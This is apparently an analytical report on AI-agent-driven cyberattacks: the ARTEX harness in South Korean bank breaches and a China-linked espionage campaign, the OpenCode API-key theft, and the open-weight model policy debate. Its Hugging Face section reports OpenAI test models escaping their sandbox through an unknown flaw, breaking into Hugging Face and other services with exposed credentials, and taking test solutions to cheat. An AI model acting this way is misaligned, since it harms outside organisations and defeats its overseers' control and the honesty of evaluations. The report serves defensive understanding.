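Cheap tokens help a novice less than an expert if the novice chooses targets badly. If a novice succeeded only once in a hundred attempts, each breach would cost $417 instead of $50. Many people could still afford that, but it is no longer a trivial amount.

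### The skills that remain

Choosing a target takes some knowledge of where the money is. The operator in SOCRadar's card-theft case went after payment processors. An agent could probably have suggested that, but someone would have had to think to ask. A person who just tells an agent to break into shops may end up with access to a hundred product support pages instead.

It is harder to judge how well agents stay hidden. The VAPOR PANDA agents deliberately avoided computers protected by endpoint detection and response, software that watches a machine for signs of an intruder. So agents can take some care to avoid detection, at least when an experienced group directs them. But defenders can look for the traces that Dekel and Fakterman found, and novices are less likely to recognise such traces or know how much they matter.

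But some crimes don't need long concealment. An extortionist eventually has to contact the victim, and a thief who copies card numbers in an afternoon may not care if the company notices the next day. Poor concealment is a bigger problem for spies, who often want to stay in a network for months.

Making money may be the longest-lasting obstacle for novices, because agents do little to help them find buyers, set up payment channels or judge whom to trust. But criminals have long been able to buy such services from one another, so a novice may not need to learn every part of the work. And some novices don't need to make money, because they want attention or the satisfaction of causing trouble.

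The forecast's conclusion is therefore believable as a claim about breaking in, but too broad if it means that unskilled people will soon match skilled criminals throughout an attack. Meyers's emphasis in September supports the narrower reading. SiliconANGLE reported from its interview with him that the speed of the new tools, more than any new technique, was leaving defenders with less time. Familiar techniques used faster are a serious problem for organisations that fix flaws slowly, but much less so for those that have already fixed them.

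### Which attacks CrowdStrike sees

Meyers also said in September that CrowdStrike had tracked about 26 adversaries using agents over the previous 30 days. Four groups are a small selection by comparison, and a security company has good reason to write about the interesting cases. A novice who gives up after an agent fails against 50 websites will probably never appear in a threat report, so the published cases tend to make agents look more successful than they are.

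A second bias works in the other direction. Careless attackers are easier to find than careful ones, so researchers may see too many clumsy users and too few experts. If so, the known cases exaggerate the share of agent attacks that low-skilled people carry out and understate how well the best users do. The two biases don't necessarily cancel out, because the first affects the success rate and the second affects the mix of attackers.

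The two biases make it risky to estimate from four groups how dangerous a typical novice will be in a year, but neither undermines the finding that groups with simple harnesses broke into real organisations.

### CrowdStrike's commercial interest

CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* promotes Charlotte AI, the company's automated security analyst, as having the speed and scale needed to counter attackers who use AI. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, made a similar case at the company's customer conference in September. Alspach reports that Kurtz argued the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did little damage only because their goal was limited, and that security tools had not stopped them. He then presented CrowdStrike's plan to bring the most capable AI models to defence teams.

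The warnings may also help CrowdStrike's business. *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (Thoelcke, 2026), an article for the investment site 24/7 Wall St., reported that Kurtz called the current threats the worst of his career and that the company's results suggested it was benefiting financially from them.

This interest is a reason to trust CrowdStrike's observations more than its predictions. Inventing an intrusion would be risky because CrowdStrike's customers and competitors examine the same attacks. Predicting that low-skilled hackers will become "a lot more dangerous" carries little risk, since almost any bad year could seem to confirm it.

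CrowdStrike's warning has outside support, but some of it comes from companies with similar interests. Amazon and Google sell cloud services and security products, and Unit 42 belongs to one of CrowdStrike's competitors. Their agreement is still some evidence because they saw different attacks, and Amazon is more cautious than CrowdStrike about what a weak attacker can achieve. Snorre Fagerland's evidence supports the warning more strongly because the Cairn agents did advanced work with little guidance, though he could not tell how much the person who wrote their instructions knew.

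## The South Korean bank breaches and an espionage campaign with the same tool

In October 2026, CrowdStrike described two users of ARTEX: an unidentified hacker who stole customer data from South Korean financial firms, and VAPOR PANDA, an espionage group that it links to China. Both ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek's models, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the results depend on the tool and how much on the person directing it.

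### ARTEX and its developer

A Chinese security engineer who uses the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026. The Wall Street Journal has identified the engineer as Li Puhua, according to *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 2026). In September, the tool won a Chinese contest for AI agents that attack and defend computer systems, according to *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (정, 2026), an article for the South Korean site iNews24.

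In ARTEX, a main agent hands work to planner and worker agents, which add what they learn to a shared graph. The graph is similar to Cairn's blackboard, and ARTEX's documentation named Cairn as a design reference. Users choose which company's model to connect. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the bureau's 13 November alert, lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the options. Because Li published the source code, users can also change the agents' roles, tools and order of work.

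Large companies have good reasons to want such a tool, because they own many systems that their security staff seldom check, such as a supplier portal or an application that one department set up years ago, and paying people to test them all is expensive. According to the FBI, ARTEX is especially good at finding flaws in neglected systems like these. Criminals can also use it to find and exploit the flaws before the company repairs them.

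Li relied on written notices to separate the two uses. The tool's GitHub page limited it to personal learning, code research and local technical checks, and told users not to test live websites, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne as *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). 정 reports that the developer added an explicit ban on break-ins and data theft only after news of the bank breaches.

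In a statement on GitHub on 8 October, Li denied any involvement in the attacks and said that ARTEX would become closed source and receive no more updates. There would also be no more public versions or support, The Straits Times reported in *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The code disappeared from public view at about the same time.

The withdrawal came too late to have much effect. People who had already downloaded ARTEX kept it, and five weeks later the FBI found modified copies, archived copies and a paid edition still in circulation. ReversingLabs, a security company, sorted 184 samples into 11 families of modified copies, some of them renamed. In early November researchers counted more than 1,600 publicly reachable ARTEX control consoles. Some probably belonged to honest testers, as some of the Cairn panels did, so the count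 is better evidence of how widely ARTEX was used than of how often it was used for crime.

Some ARTEX users were themselves exposed to attack. YAC News cites a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, about a packaged copy of ARTEX with a hidden backdoor that let outsiders control the computer running it. People or automated systems had downloaded the package about 9,000 times. In early November, 62 internet-facing installations were running it, equal to about 4% of the exposed consoles. The Alliance found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor.

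### The breaches in South Korea

*South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that news of the bank breaches emerged on 30 September. By 5 October, seven firms had reported leaks. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) lists them as four banks (Shinhan, KB Kookmin, Hana and Busan), two savings banks (Yegaram and Welcome) and the lender Hyundai Capital. Two other large banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, had noticed attempts but had not confirmed any leaks.

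Park put the number of people affected at more than 67,000, and Smalley at 68,000 or more. Yegaram reported about 40,000 people and Shinhan about 25,000, which together make up more than 95% of the total. KB Kookmin and Hana, two of the country's largest banks, reported only 119 and 89.

The stolen data included names, contact details, resident registration numbers, annual incomes and loan limits. The chairman of the Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, said there was no sign of a leak of data that thieves could use directly for unauthorised payments. But a later report, Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), relays an article from the security site BleepingComputer that said the attacks had exposed credit card information and caused outages at some firms. Both accounts could be right if the card information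 was too incomplete to pay with, but neither is detailed enough to confirm this.

Even without card numbers, a fraudster who knows a person's phone number, income and borrowing limit can pose convincingly as that person's bank and offer a loan. The regulator warned about such scams on 6 October.

The attacker got in through side systems rather than the banks' main ones. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker entered one bank through a service that let loan brokers check on applications, and another through a system that supported employees' work on mobile phones. The FBI says ARTEX is good at finding side systems of this kind. Park reports that the attacker probably also tried usernames and passwords stolen in earlier breaches. Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana had together spent nearly 124 billion won ($92 million) on information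 security the year before.

Hwang Suk-jin, a professor of information security at Dongguk University, thought this indirect route explained why the losses were limited. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) compares the bank leaks with two recent South Korean breaches that affected nearly 40 million users of the streaming service Tving and 33 million users of the retailer Coupang. The Coupang breach was almost 500 times as large as all the bank leaks combined. Hwang also warned that the October attacks might have been a trial run for something larger.

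### What the attacker left in the open

South Korean experts suspected AI before CrowdStrike published anything. Lim Jong-in, a professor at Korea University, argued that people would have needed weeks or months to attack so many firms. Speed alone is weak evidence, since ordinary scanning programs are also fast and several people could have divided the work. Investigators found stronger evidence on some of the web servers involved in the attacks, which displayed a Chinese title that belongs to ARTEX's control console.

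Coker reports that CrowdStrike traced all the attacks to a single internet address. A server at that address was running ARTEX, and the attacker had left a folder on it open to the internet. In that folder, CrowdStrike found instructions in Chinese on how a model should carry out penetration tests. The instructions mentioned a second server, in Hong Kong, whose open folders contained ARTEX settings, records of Claude Code sessions and notes that the harness had saved.

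Bot Mutiny links this material to the bank breaches with high confidence because the targets in the attacker's records overlapped with the firms already named in the press. The server and the ARTEX console also support the link, and the banks had confirmed that data were missing.

According to Coker, the attacker used ARTEX mainly to find vulnerabilities and break into particular services. Those steps usually take the most skill, but it is unclear from the press accounts how much the agents did on their own, including how often the attacker intervened and whether the attacker or ARTEX chose the brokers' service. CrowdStrike cautioned that nobody had confirmed the total number of victims.

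### Which models the attacker used

The attacker's files offer unusually direct evidence that a harness can run a model from a company other than its maker. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, but CrowdStrike found that some of those sessions ran on other companies' models, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and the American model Grok 4.6.

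Much of the coverage blurred the distinction between Claude Code and the Claude model. Coker wrote that the attacker used ARTEX alongside "Anthropic's Claude AI model", and the Reuters story in AsiaOne listed Claude as one of the language models. According to both reports, the attacker asked Claude for help selling the data. That may be true, or the attacker may have typed the question into Claude Code while it was running GLM or Grok. Bot Mutiny was more careful and pointed out that BleepingComputer's report doesn't identify the model behind the attacker's other Claude Code sessions.

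The saved notes that some accounts call "Claude memory files" don't resolve the question, since a harness can store notes with any model. Account or billing records would, and Anthropic presumably has them, but the company did not immediately reply to Reuters. Until someone publishes such records, outsiders can't tell from this case whether Claude's guardrails failed, because they don't know which requests reached Claude.

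It is also hard to say how much responsibility DeepSeek bears. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably bought access to DeepSeek's model through a reseller. If so, DeepSeek may have seen the attacker's requests only under the reseller's account, mixed in with those of other customers, which would have made it hard to ban the attacker alone.

The choice of model was typical. The FBI reported that Chinese models were the most common on ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, and that DeepSeek's Flash family dominated because it was capable and cheap and seemed to have few guardrails against use in attacks.

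### The suspect and the motive

The best clue to the attacker's identity is weak. In one Claude Code session, the user asked for help writing a résumé for a security researcher and gave an age of 26, a university and a location in Guangdong province in southern China. CrowdStrike thought the details probably belonged to the attacker. However, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026), the user had first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19. The résumé could be genuine, embellished or made up for a false identity. When Reuters called a phone number from CrowdStrike's report, the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter.

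CrowdStrike described the attacker, with moderate confidence, as "likely a Chinese speaker and financially motivated", citing ARTEX's Chinese origin and the attacker's Chinese-language prompts. Neither is evidence of a financial motive. The prompts are decent evidence that the attacker speaks Chinese, but the tool's origin is much weaker evidence because anyone could download ARTEX. Lim warned against blaming China on the basis of the tool's origin.

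The sources conflict on the motive. CrowdStrike reported that the attacker had asked where people usually sell stolen Korean data and had looked for Telegram groups that trade it, but Bot Mutiny relays BleepingComputer's account that the records showed no specific plan to make money. The FBI also calls the attacks financially motivated, but it credits CrowdStrike among others for its information on this case, so its agreement may add little evidence.

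The two accounts may describe the same person. Someone who steals data and only then asks where to sell it hopes for money but has no plan for getting it. This could be a hacker with little criminal experience who found it easier to break in with the agents' help than to sell the data, or a researcher who broke in out of curiosity and then became greedy. There is no public evidence that anyone bought the data.

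### How South Korea responded

President Lee Jae Myung ordered a thorough investigation on Sunday 4 October, and financial authorities held an emergency meeting the same day. On 6 October, a day before CrowdStrike published its findings, he said that AI had made it possible "to hack with ease even without specialized skills", according to Smalley. The case only partly supports his claim. The open folders and the questions about selling data suggest an amateur, but somebody had also written detailed instructions for penetration tests, and the résumé was for a job in security. Nobody has established how skilled this hacker was, so the case also gives only partial support to CrowdStrike's forecast about low-skilled hackers.

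Police formally opened their investigation on 6 October with a team of 28 (The Korea Times, *Police launch probe into recent cyber attacks at financial firms*, 2026). Three days later they expanded the team to 43 and added specialists in digital forensics and international cooperation (Jhoo, *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists*, 2026). They were considering whether a lone hacker or an organised group was responsible.

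Investigators had made little progress tracing the attacker through internet addresses. By 8 October, police had identified 28 addresses, most of which the attacker had used to hide the real origin of the attacks. The financial supervisor separately counted 33 addresses, which it traced to at least 12 countries. If the suspect does live in China, an arrest would depend heavily on Chinese cooperation. No arrest appears to have been made by early December.

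The regulator's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, admitted at a parliamentary hearing on 8 October that "even in some very basic areas, our response has been inadequate." The same day, a parliamentary committee agreed to summon the heads of the five largest commercial banks for questioning on 19 October about their responsibility for security failures.

The chairman also wanted banks to use AI in their defence, but South Korea's network-separation rules limit this. The rules keep financial firms' internal systems apart from outside networks, so a bank can't freely connect them to another company's AI service. Regulators had been discussing an exception for security work since June, before the breaches, so that banks could use outside AI services to find flaws sooner.

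The breaches can support either side of this debate. The attacker got in through flaws that an AI tool might have found earlier if the banks had been running one. But the attacker got only part of the data because the core systems stayed out of reach, and separation may have been one reason they did. Each new connection to an outside service is something else an attacker could take over, and the FBI warns that ARTEX's agents can map such relationships between organisations and enter through the weaker partner.

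A narrow exception would keep most of the protection. The attacker entered systems that already served brokers and employees outside the bank, so an outside AI service could test similar systems without access to the core network. To test the core network, a bank could run an open-weight model on its own computers. This would cost more and might mean using a weaker model, but it would not require an outside connection.

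### VAPOR PANDA

On 29 October CrowdStrike described a much larger campaign by VAPOR PANDA, which overlaps with a group that the security company Trend Micro calls Earth Estries. VAPOR PANDA began using ARTEX on 17 October, and within 11 days it had aimed the tool at more than 200 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). CrowdStrike had not seen the group use AI in its attacks before.

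The target list looks like one a spy agency would choose. It included foreign ministries on several continents, the offices of a European country's president and prime minister, telecommunications providers, and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear technology. It had no shops or card processors, the targets Cairn's users favour.

CrowdStrike learned this because the attackers' control server intermittently exposed their tools, their target files and the agents' transcripts (Bot Mutiny, *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek*, 2026). If CrowdStrike's attribution is right, at least one experienced espionage group sometimes failed to secure its dashboard, although Snorre Fagerland had assumed that state hackers know how to do this.

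CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations, where they installed a backdoor called BLOODALCHEMY. It also saw attempts to guess or find passwords at 12 or more others. The nine are less than 5% of the targets, but some were important. Bot Mutiny reports extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a probable one at a third, and a breach of an interior ministry in the Middle East.

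Trent also cites press comments that about 70% of the targets showed "confirmed or moderate-confidence evidence of intrusion", which would be at least 140 organisations. This far higher figure may rest on a broader definition of intrusion. It might include cases where an agent ran one command on a forgotten web server but had no access to a ministry's mail. Nine is the safer number for serious intrusions, though the true total is probably somewhat higher, since CrowdStrike can't look inside every victim. Neither CrowdStrike's report nor BleepingComputer's article on it cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

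At their busiest, the agents issued more than 1,500 commands an hour. According to Trent, a person at a keyboard had historically managed about 40. *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (bangkokbiznews, 2026) gives the difference as 37 times human speed, though the agents didn't necessarily make progress that much faster.

The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. The human operator stepped in at decision points with instructions in Chinese, for example to collect administrators' passwords or find out which machines had security software. The earlier finding that the agents avoided protected computers needs qualifying, because at one pharmaceutical company the operator had told them to look for unprotected ones.

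The operator also supplied information that no model could have worked out. For the attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a copy of its mail directory from 2022, with keys that the body had apparently never replaced, and another key that the operator said came from a leak in 2024. The agents used these to read officials' mail and reach the internal network, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*. Forlini's phrase "AI agent babysitters" suits this operator better than the hacker behind the 1,200-site campaign, who seems to have left the agents alone.

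Zorz describes another campaign, in which hackers used an agent for only the middle of the attack. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found Chinese-speaking hackers using an open-source harness called CyberStrikeAI against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. A person broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Once the hackers installed the agent, the agent took three to four days to gain control of the network's main administrator accounts.

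CrowdStrike wrote that ARTEX let a small team pursue "a wider target set than manual operations would support", without changing the group's basic mission. The techniques were familiar. Part of the apparent growth in targets may come from better visibility, because CrowdStrike found this campaign through an open server that contained the target files and may never have had such a complete list for the group's earlier work.

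### One harness, two users

| | South Korean breaches | VAPOR PANDA |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Late September to early October | 11 days from 17 October |
| Attacker | Unidentified, probably a Chinese speaker | Espionage group that CrowdStrike links to China |
| Known targets | At least nine banks | More than 200 organisations |
| Models behind ARTEX | Mainly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Mainly DeepSeek, plus an unidentified commercial model |
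| Known result | Leaks at seven firms, affecting about 68,000 people | Activity inside nine organisations |
| Who confirmed it | The victims and the regulator | CrowdStrike alone |
| Sources | AsiaOne; Coker; Smalley | Bot Mutiny; The Hacker News |

The success rates in the table aren't comparable, even though the lesser-known hacker's is far higher. The South Korean figures come mostly from firms that noticed an attack and reported it, so any number of failed attacks could be missing. The VAPOR PANDA figures come from the attackers' own files, which list targets whether or not the agents got in.

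ARTEX let both attackers work on many organisations within days, and in both cases it got in through old or neglected weaknesses. The bank hacker took customer records from side systems and seems not to have known where to sell them. But VAPOR PANDA's operator started with a store of stolen keys, had a backdoor for keeping access, and had a use for the material.

Experience is the obvious explanation for the gap, but banks may also defend their core systems better than some ministries do, and the unidentified second model may have been considerably stronger than DeepSeek's. Still, the keys from 2022 and 2024 did not come from the model, and a newcomer who downloaded the same harness would not have had them.

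Other attackers use ARTEX too. Microsoft has reported separate activity by a group it calls Storm-0940, and it linked Chinese state-backed hackers to the use of ARTEX in a breach of the software company ConnectWise, which led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 customer accounts. Amazon found one campaign that used real-time deepfakes against the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to the whole class of such tools, calling ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). An attacker who lost one harness could switch to another, since Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and modified copies of ARTEX are all available.

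## OpenCode, Hugging Face and the dispute over open-weight models

Since the summer of 2026, AI companies and American officials have argued over whether anyone should be able to download the most capable AI models. In her October article for Fortune, Forlini illustrated this dispute with the July attack on Hugging Face, then turned to the attack on OpenCode, which had happened days earlier. Neither case fits the dispute well, because OpenAI's own closed models carried out the Hugging Face attack, and no published account identifies the model used against OpenCode.

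### The attack on OpenCode

Anomaly develops OpenCode, an open-source harness for programmers much like Claude Code. The company's chief executive claimed about 13 million monthly users in July, Poireault (2026) reports in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*.

Programmers run OpenCode on their own computers, but teams can also use an online service called OpenCode Console. A team saves its API keys there. An API key is a secret string of characters that identifies the account a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google should bill. Console adds the key to each request, so team members can use the models without seeing the key.

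On the night of 16 October, an intruder got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. OpenCode warned some Console users that their saved keys "may have been exposed". Forlini wrote that the attackers broke into user accounts, but OpenCode described a single intrusion into its own system. Anyone who copied a key could spend the owner's money at the AI provider without logging in to the owner's OpenCode account.

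Forlini also wrote that the attack affected 1.4% of OpenCode's users, but The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) specifies that the figure is 1.4% of Console users. OpenCode has not published the number of people affected. Because Console is optional, the number is presumably much smaller than 182,000, which is 1.4% of all 13 million monthly users.

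Preston Zeller, an OpenCode user, claimed a loss of $1,700, the highest in the English-language reports. Another user, Colin Parsons, reported $281 of unauthorised use on an OpenAI key and $168 on an Anthropic key. A Reddit user reported about €200 of Google usage. According to 新智元's *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026), some accounts ran down to zero and were then topped up automatically. These reports come from the users themselves, and OpenCode has not confirmed that anyone copied or used a key. But stolen keys would explain why several people reported strange bills just after the breach.

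It is much less clear that the attacker was an AI agent. On 18 October Dax Raad, a co-founder of OpenCode, posted on X that attackers had been trying to get into its systems non-stop for 48 hours. Forlini attributed these attempts to an autonomous AI model. Neither her article nor the other reports explain how OpenCode could tell, and constant activity is weak evidence because ordinary attack scripts also run around the clock. The 48 hours began at about the night of the breach, but OpenCode has not said whether the same attacker was responsible for both. This may well have been an agentic attack, but the public evidence is much weaker than for the Cairn and ARTEX campaigns, where researchers read the agents' own records.

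The intruder could at least steal access to AI models. OpenCode called the breach "related to a large-scale distillation attack". In distillation, a developer collects huge numbers of answers from one model and uses them to train another. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic said in September that the labs behind such campaigns reach its models partly through stolen API keys. Stolen keys suit this purpose because the victim pays and the requests appear to come from an established customer. But thieves also resell keys, and OpenCode has not named a suspect or explained the connection to distillation.

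OpenCode emailed the affected users on the morning of 17 October and told them to revoke their keys with each provider. Deleting a key from Console or setting a spending limit there would not have stopped a thief, who could use a copied key directly with the provider until the provider revoked it. OpenCode also alerted Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. 新智元 quotes Lydia Hallie of Anthropic as saying that the company had revoked all the Claude keys it suspected had leaked.

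OpenCode responded quickly but published little that would help other companies avoid the same attack. It did not explain how the intruder had reached the old system or when the access began. Raad stressed that the breach had not affected OpenCode itself, and that keys saved on a user's computer never reach the company.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

Three months earlier, Hugging Face had found AI agents intruding in its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the agents got in through the system for processing datasets, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters (groups of linked servers) over a weekend. The agents reached a limited set of internal data. The company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its platform.

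Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to sort through security signals, and it detected the intrusion when several signals together pointed to a break-in. The company then used its own AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruding agents had done. The analysis took hours, where people would usually have taken days.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This meant giving them the attacker's real commands and code, and the providers' guardrails blocked those requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker preparing one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the log, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

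Some press accounts, including *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), reported that the company used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack as well as to analyze it. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis and does not say which model its monitoring system uses. The refusals therefore hindered the analysis, which a company needs to find every stolen password, but did not delay detection. Hugging Face did not say how much time it lost.

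Nobody at Hugging Face yet knew who was behind the attack. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, told Forlini that the company had probably caught it before the humans who started it got involved. The following day, 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its own models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it used only for research.

OpenAI had been running the models on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. To measure the models' full capabilities, it had reduced their tendency to refuse and left out the filters used in its public products. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in a piece of supporting software and used it to get online. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, broke in and took them to cheat on the test.

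OpenAI found that during the same incident the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, a day before the announcement, OpenAI had described a separate case in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub.

In July OpenAI said that its own security team had noticed the unusual activity. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes the company's later review, which found that the agents had coordinated with one another and shared exploits, and that OpenAI had missed warning signs despite evidence of suspicious behaviour.

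### Would a different goal have caused more damage?

Alspach reports that George Kurtz thought only the agents' limited goal had spared Hugging Face. His reasons were that the agents had administrator access to several internal clusters, and that the security tools recorded plenty of suspicious activity but did not raise enough alarms to get the administrators paged. Kurtz probably knew the case well, because OpenAI had brought in CrowdStrike to help check its account of what the models did.

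Hugging Face's list of repairs supports his point about the alarms, since it includes a change so that a serious warning now reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. An attacker with the same access who wanted to delete data or hold it for ransom could probably have done a lot of harm over that weekend.

Still, Kurtz gave the defence too little credit. OpenAI says Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity, so a more destructive attacker would have had days at most. The agents' narrow goal of passing a test was also their only reason to break into Hugging Face.

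Kurtz concluded that the attackers had the best AI and the defenders did not. He was introducing SafeMind, a CrowdStrike product that includes models built for defenders and tests attacks and protections on a digital copy of a customer's network. The gap at Hugging Face was smaller than his pitch suggests. Forlini cites a Business Insider report that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 was good enough to reconstruct the attack, but it may not have been good enough to stop one in progress, which is harder.

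### What Amodei proposed

In the same month, after reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, more than 50 technology companies backed an open letter against broad limits on such models. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and OpenAI added its support later, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out his position in a post the company published on 27 July.

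Forlini's October article says that Amodei and others think governments may need to restrict the distribution and use of open models, partly because powerful ones are cheap and widely available. Amodei's post is narrower. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that harmless open-weight models are a public good. His concern about cyberattacks is that open-weight models, regardless of price, can be riskier than closed ones because it is very difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them after release.

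Amodei thought that banning American businesses from using these models would do nothing about this risk, since those who misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Mandatory testing has little point unless developers must withhold a model that fails or make it safer, so Forlini was right that Amodei's proposal could restrict distribution. But it would not restrict the use of models that passed.

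Enforcement is the weak point, because a hacker can download a model from any country that allows its release. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global and include China. He thought this might be possible because China has its own reasons to prevent AI-made biological weapons. His argument is much less convincing for cyberattacks, because states use hacking to spy on one another. CrowdStrike's account of VAPOR PANDA suggests that AI agents have already made this easier for a group linked to China.

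### Do open models help attackers or defenders more?

Amodei's premises about guardrails and withdrawal are hard to dispute, but the case for limiting release also requires showing that open models help attackers more than defenders. Amodei did not claim to know this, but he thought it at least as likely as the reverse. The open letter's supporters assumed that broad access helps defenders more.

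His example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. Software is different because a developer can sometimes fix a flaw in days and send the fix to every user at once. But many organisations take a long time to install fixes, and some forget that they own the vulnerable machine. How far open models favour attackers therefore depends a good deal on how well potential victims maintain their systems.

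Delangue told Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, who already use agents and ignore everybody's rules, and that open models are the fastest way to give everyone those capabilities. During an attack, he argued, a company can't have its tools refuse to examine the attacker's code, or have its account flagged for asking. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the Hugging Face incident had helped make the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

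Releasing a model openly gives it to attackers as well as defenders. Whether this matters depends on what attackers can already get. If they have an equally good model, withholding another mainly hurts defenders. If the new model is clearly better than anything they can obtain, releasing it could give them new abilities, and they may learn to use it before most defenders do.

By this test, restricting models like GLM-5.2 now would achieve little, because copies are already in circulation. The case for limits is stronger for future models that are well ahead of anything people can download. Amodei's proposal fits this distinction, although any delay it causes may be short. He thinks distillation, which he also wants governments to crack down on, can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

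David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, responded to the refusals on X. He wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones "handle without issue", and that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". The guardrails did impair defensive security in this incident, but it doesn't follow that there is no reason for them, because the same filters may stop many people who would misuse a closed model and don't know how to set up an open one. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

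American policy had also been pushing AI companies toward stricter guardrails. In June, the administration used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that users could get past one model's guardrails on cyber tasks. It also initially asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its guardrails. This pressure gives companies good reason to refuse anything that looks like an attack, including a defender's log.

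### What the Hugging Face case proves about open models

The law firm Mishcon de Reya argued that the Hugging Face incident counts against keeping powerful models closed, because the attack did not involve open weights. This is a good objection to the view that a closed model is safe simply because outsiders can't download it, since OpenAI had complete control of the models and still failed to keep them inside the test.

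But the incident also supports Amodei's position. OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals and removed its usual filters, and the models then broke into a real company that nobody had told them to attack. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards in a similar way. If a model as capable as OpenAI's prototype were available for download, many people could run it without safeguards, and some would want to cause damage.

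OpenAI's actions afterwards also show the advantage of control. The company deactivated and encrypted the prototype and limited researchers' access to it. At OpenCode, Anthropic could cancel the Claude keys it thought had leaked. Attackers can still misuse closed models, but a provider can end the misuse once somebody notices it.

Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. Delangue's business depends on open models. Hugging Face's account is still good evidence that guardrails can obstruct defenders, because the company described a practical problem and did not use it to demand that safeguards be removed.

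Jessica Ji points out that attackers can use either open or closed models, which limits what restrictions on either kind can achieve. Stricter guardrails on closed models will push some attackers towards open ones, and limits on open models will push some towards stolen accounts and resellers. The hacker in the South Korean case seems to have used several models and switched between them without much difficulty. Such measures can still help if switching slows attackers down or leaves them with a worse model, but neither would stop a determined group.

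### Trusted access for defenders

Trusted-access schemes try to solve the refusal problem without removing guardrails for everyone. The provider checks who its customers are and lets approved defenders do security work that its models would otherwise refuse. After the July incident, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and encouraged other defenders to apply.

If Hugging Face had joined a suitable scheme beforehand, it would probably have met fewer refusals. Approved defenders can also use closed models that are better than any they could download. The provider can still watch for misuse and withdraw access, which answers Amodei's main concern about open weights.

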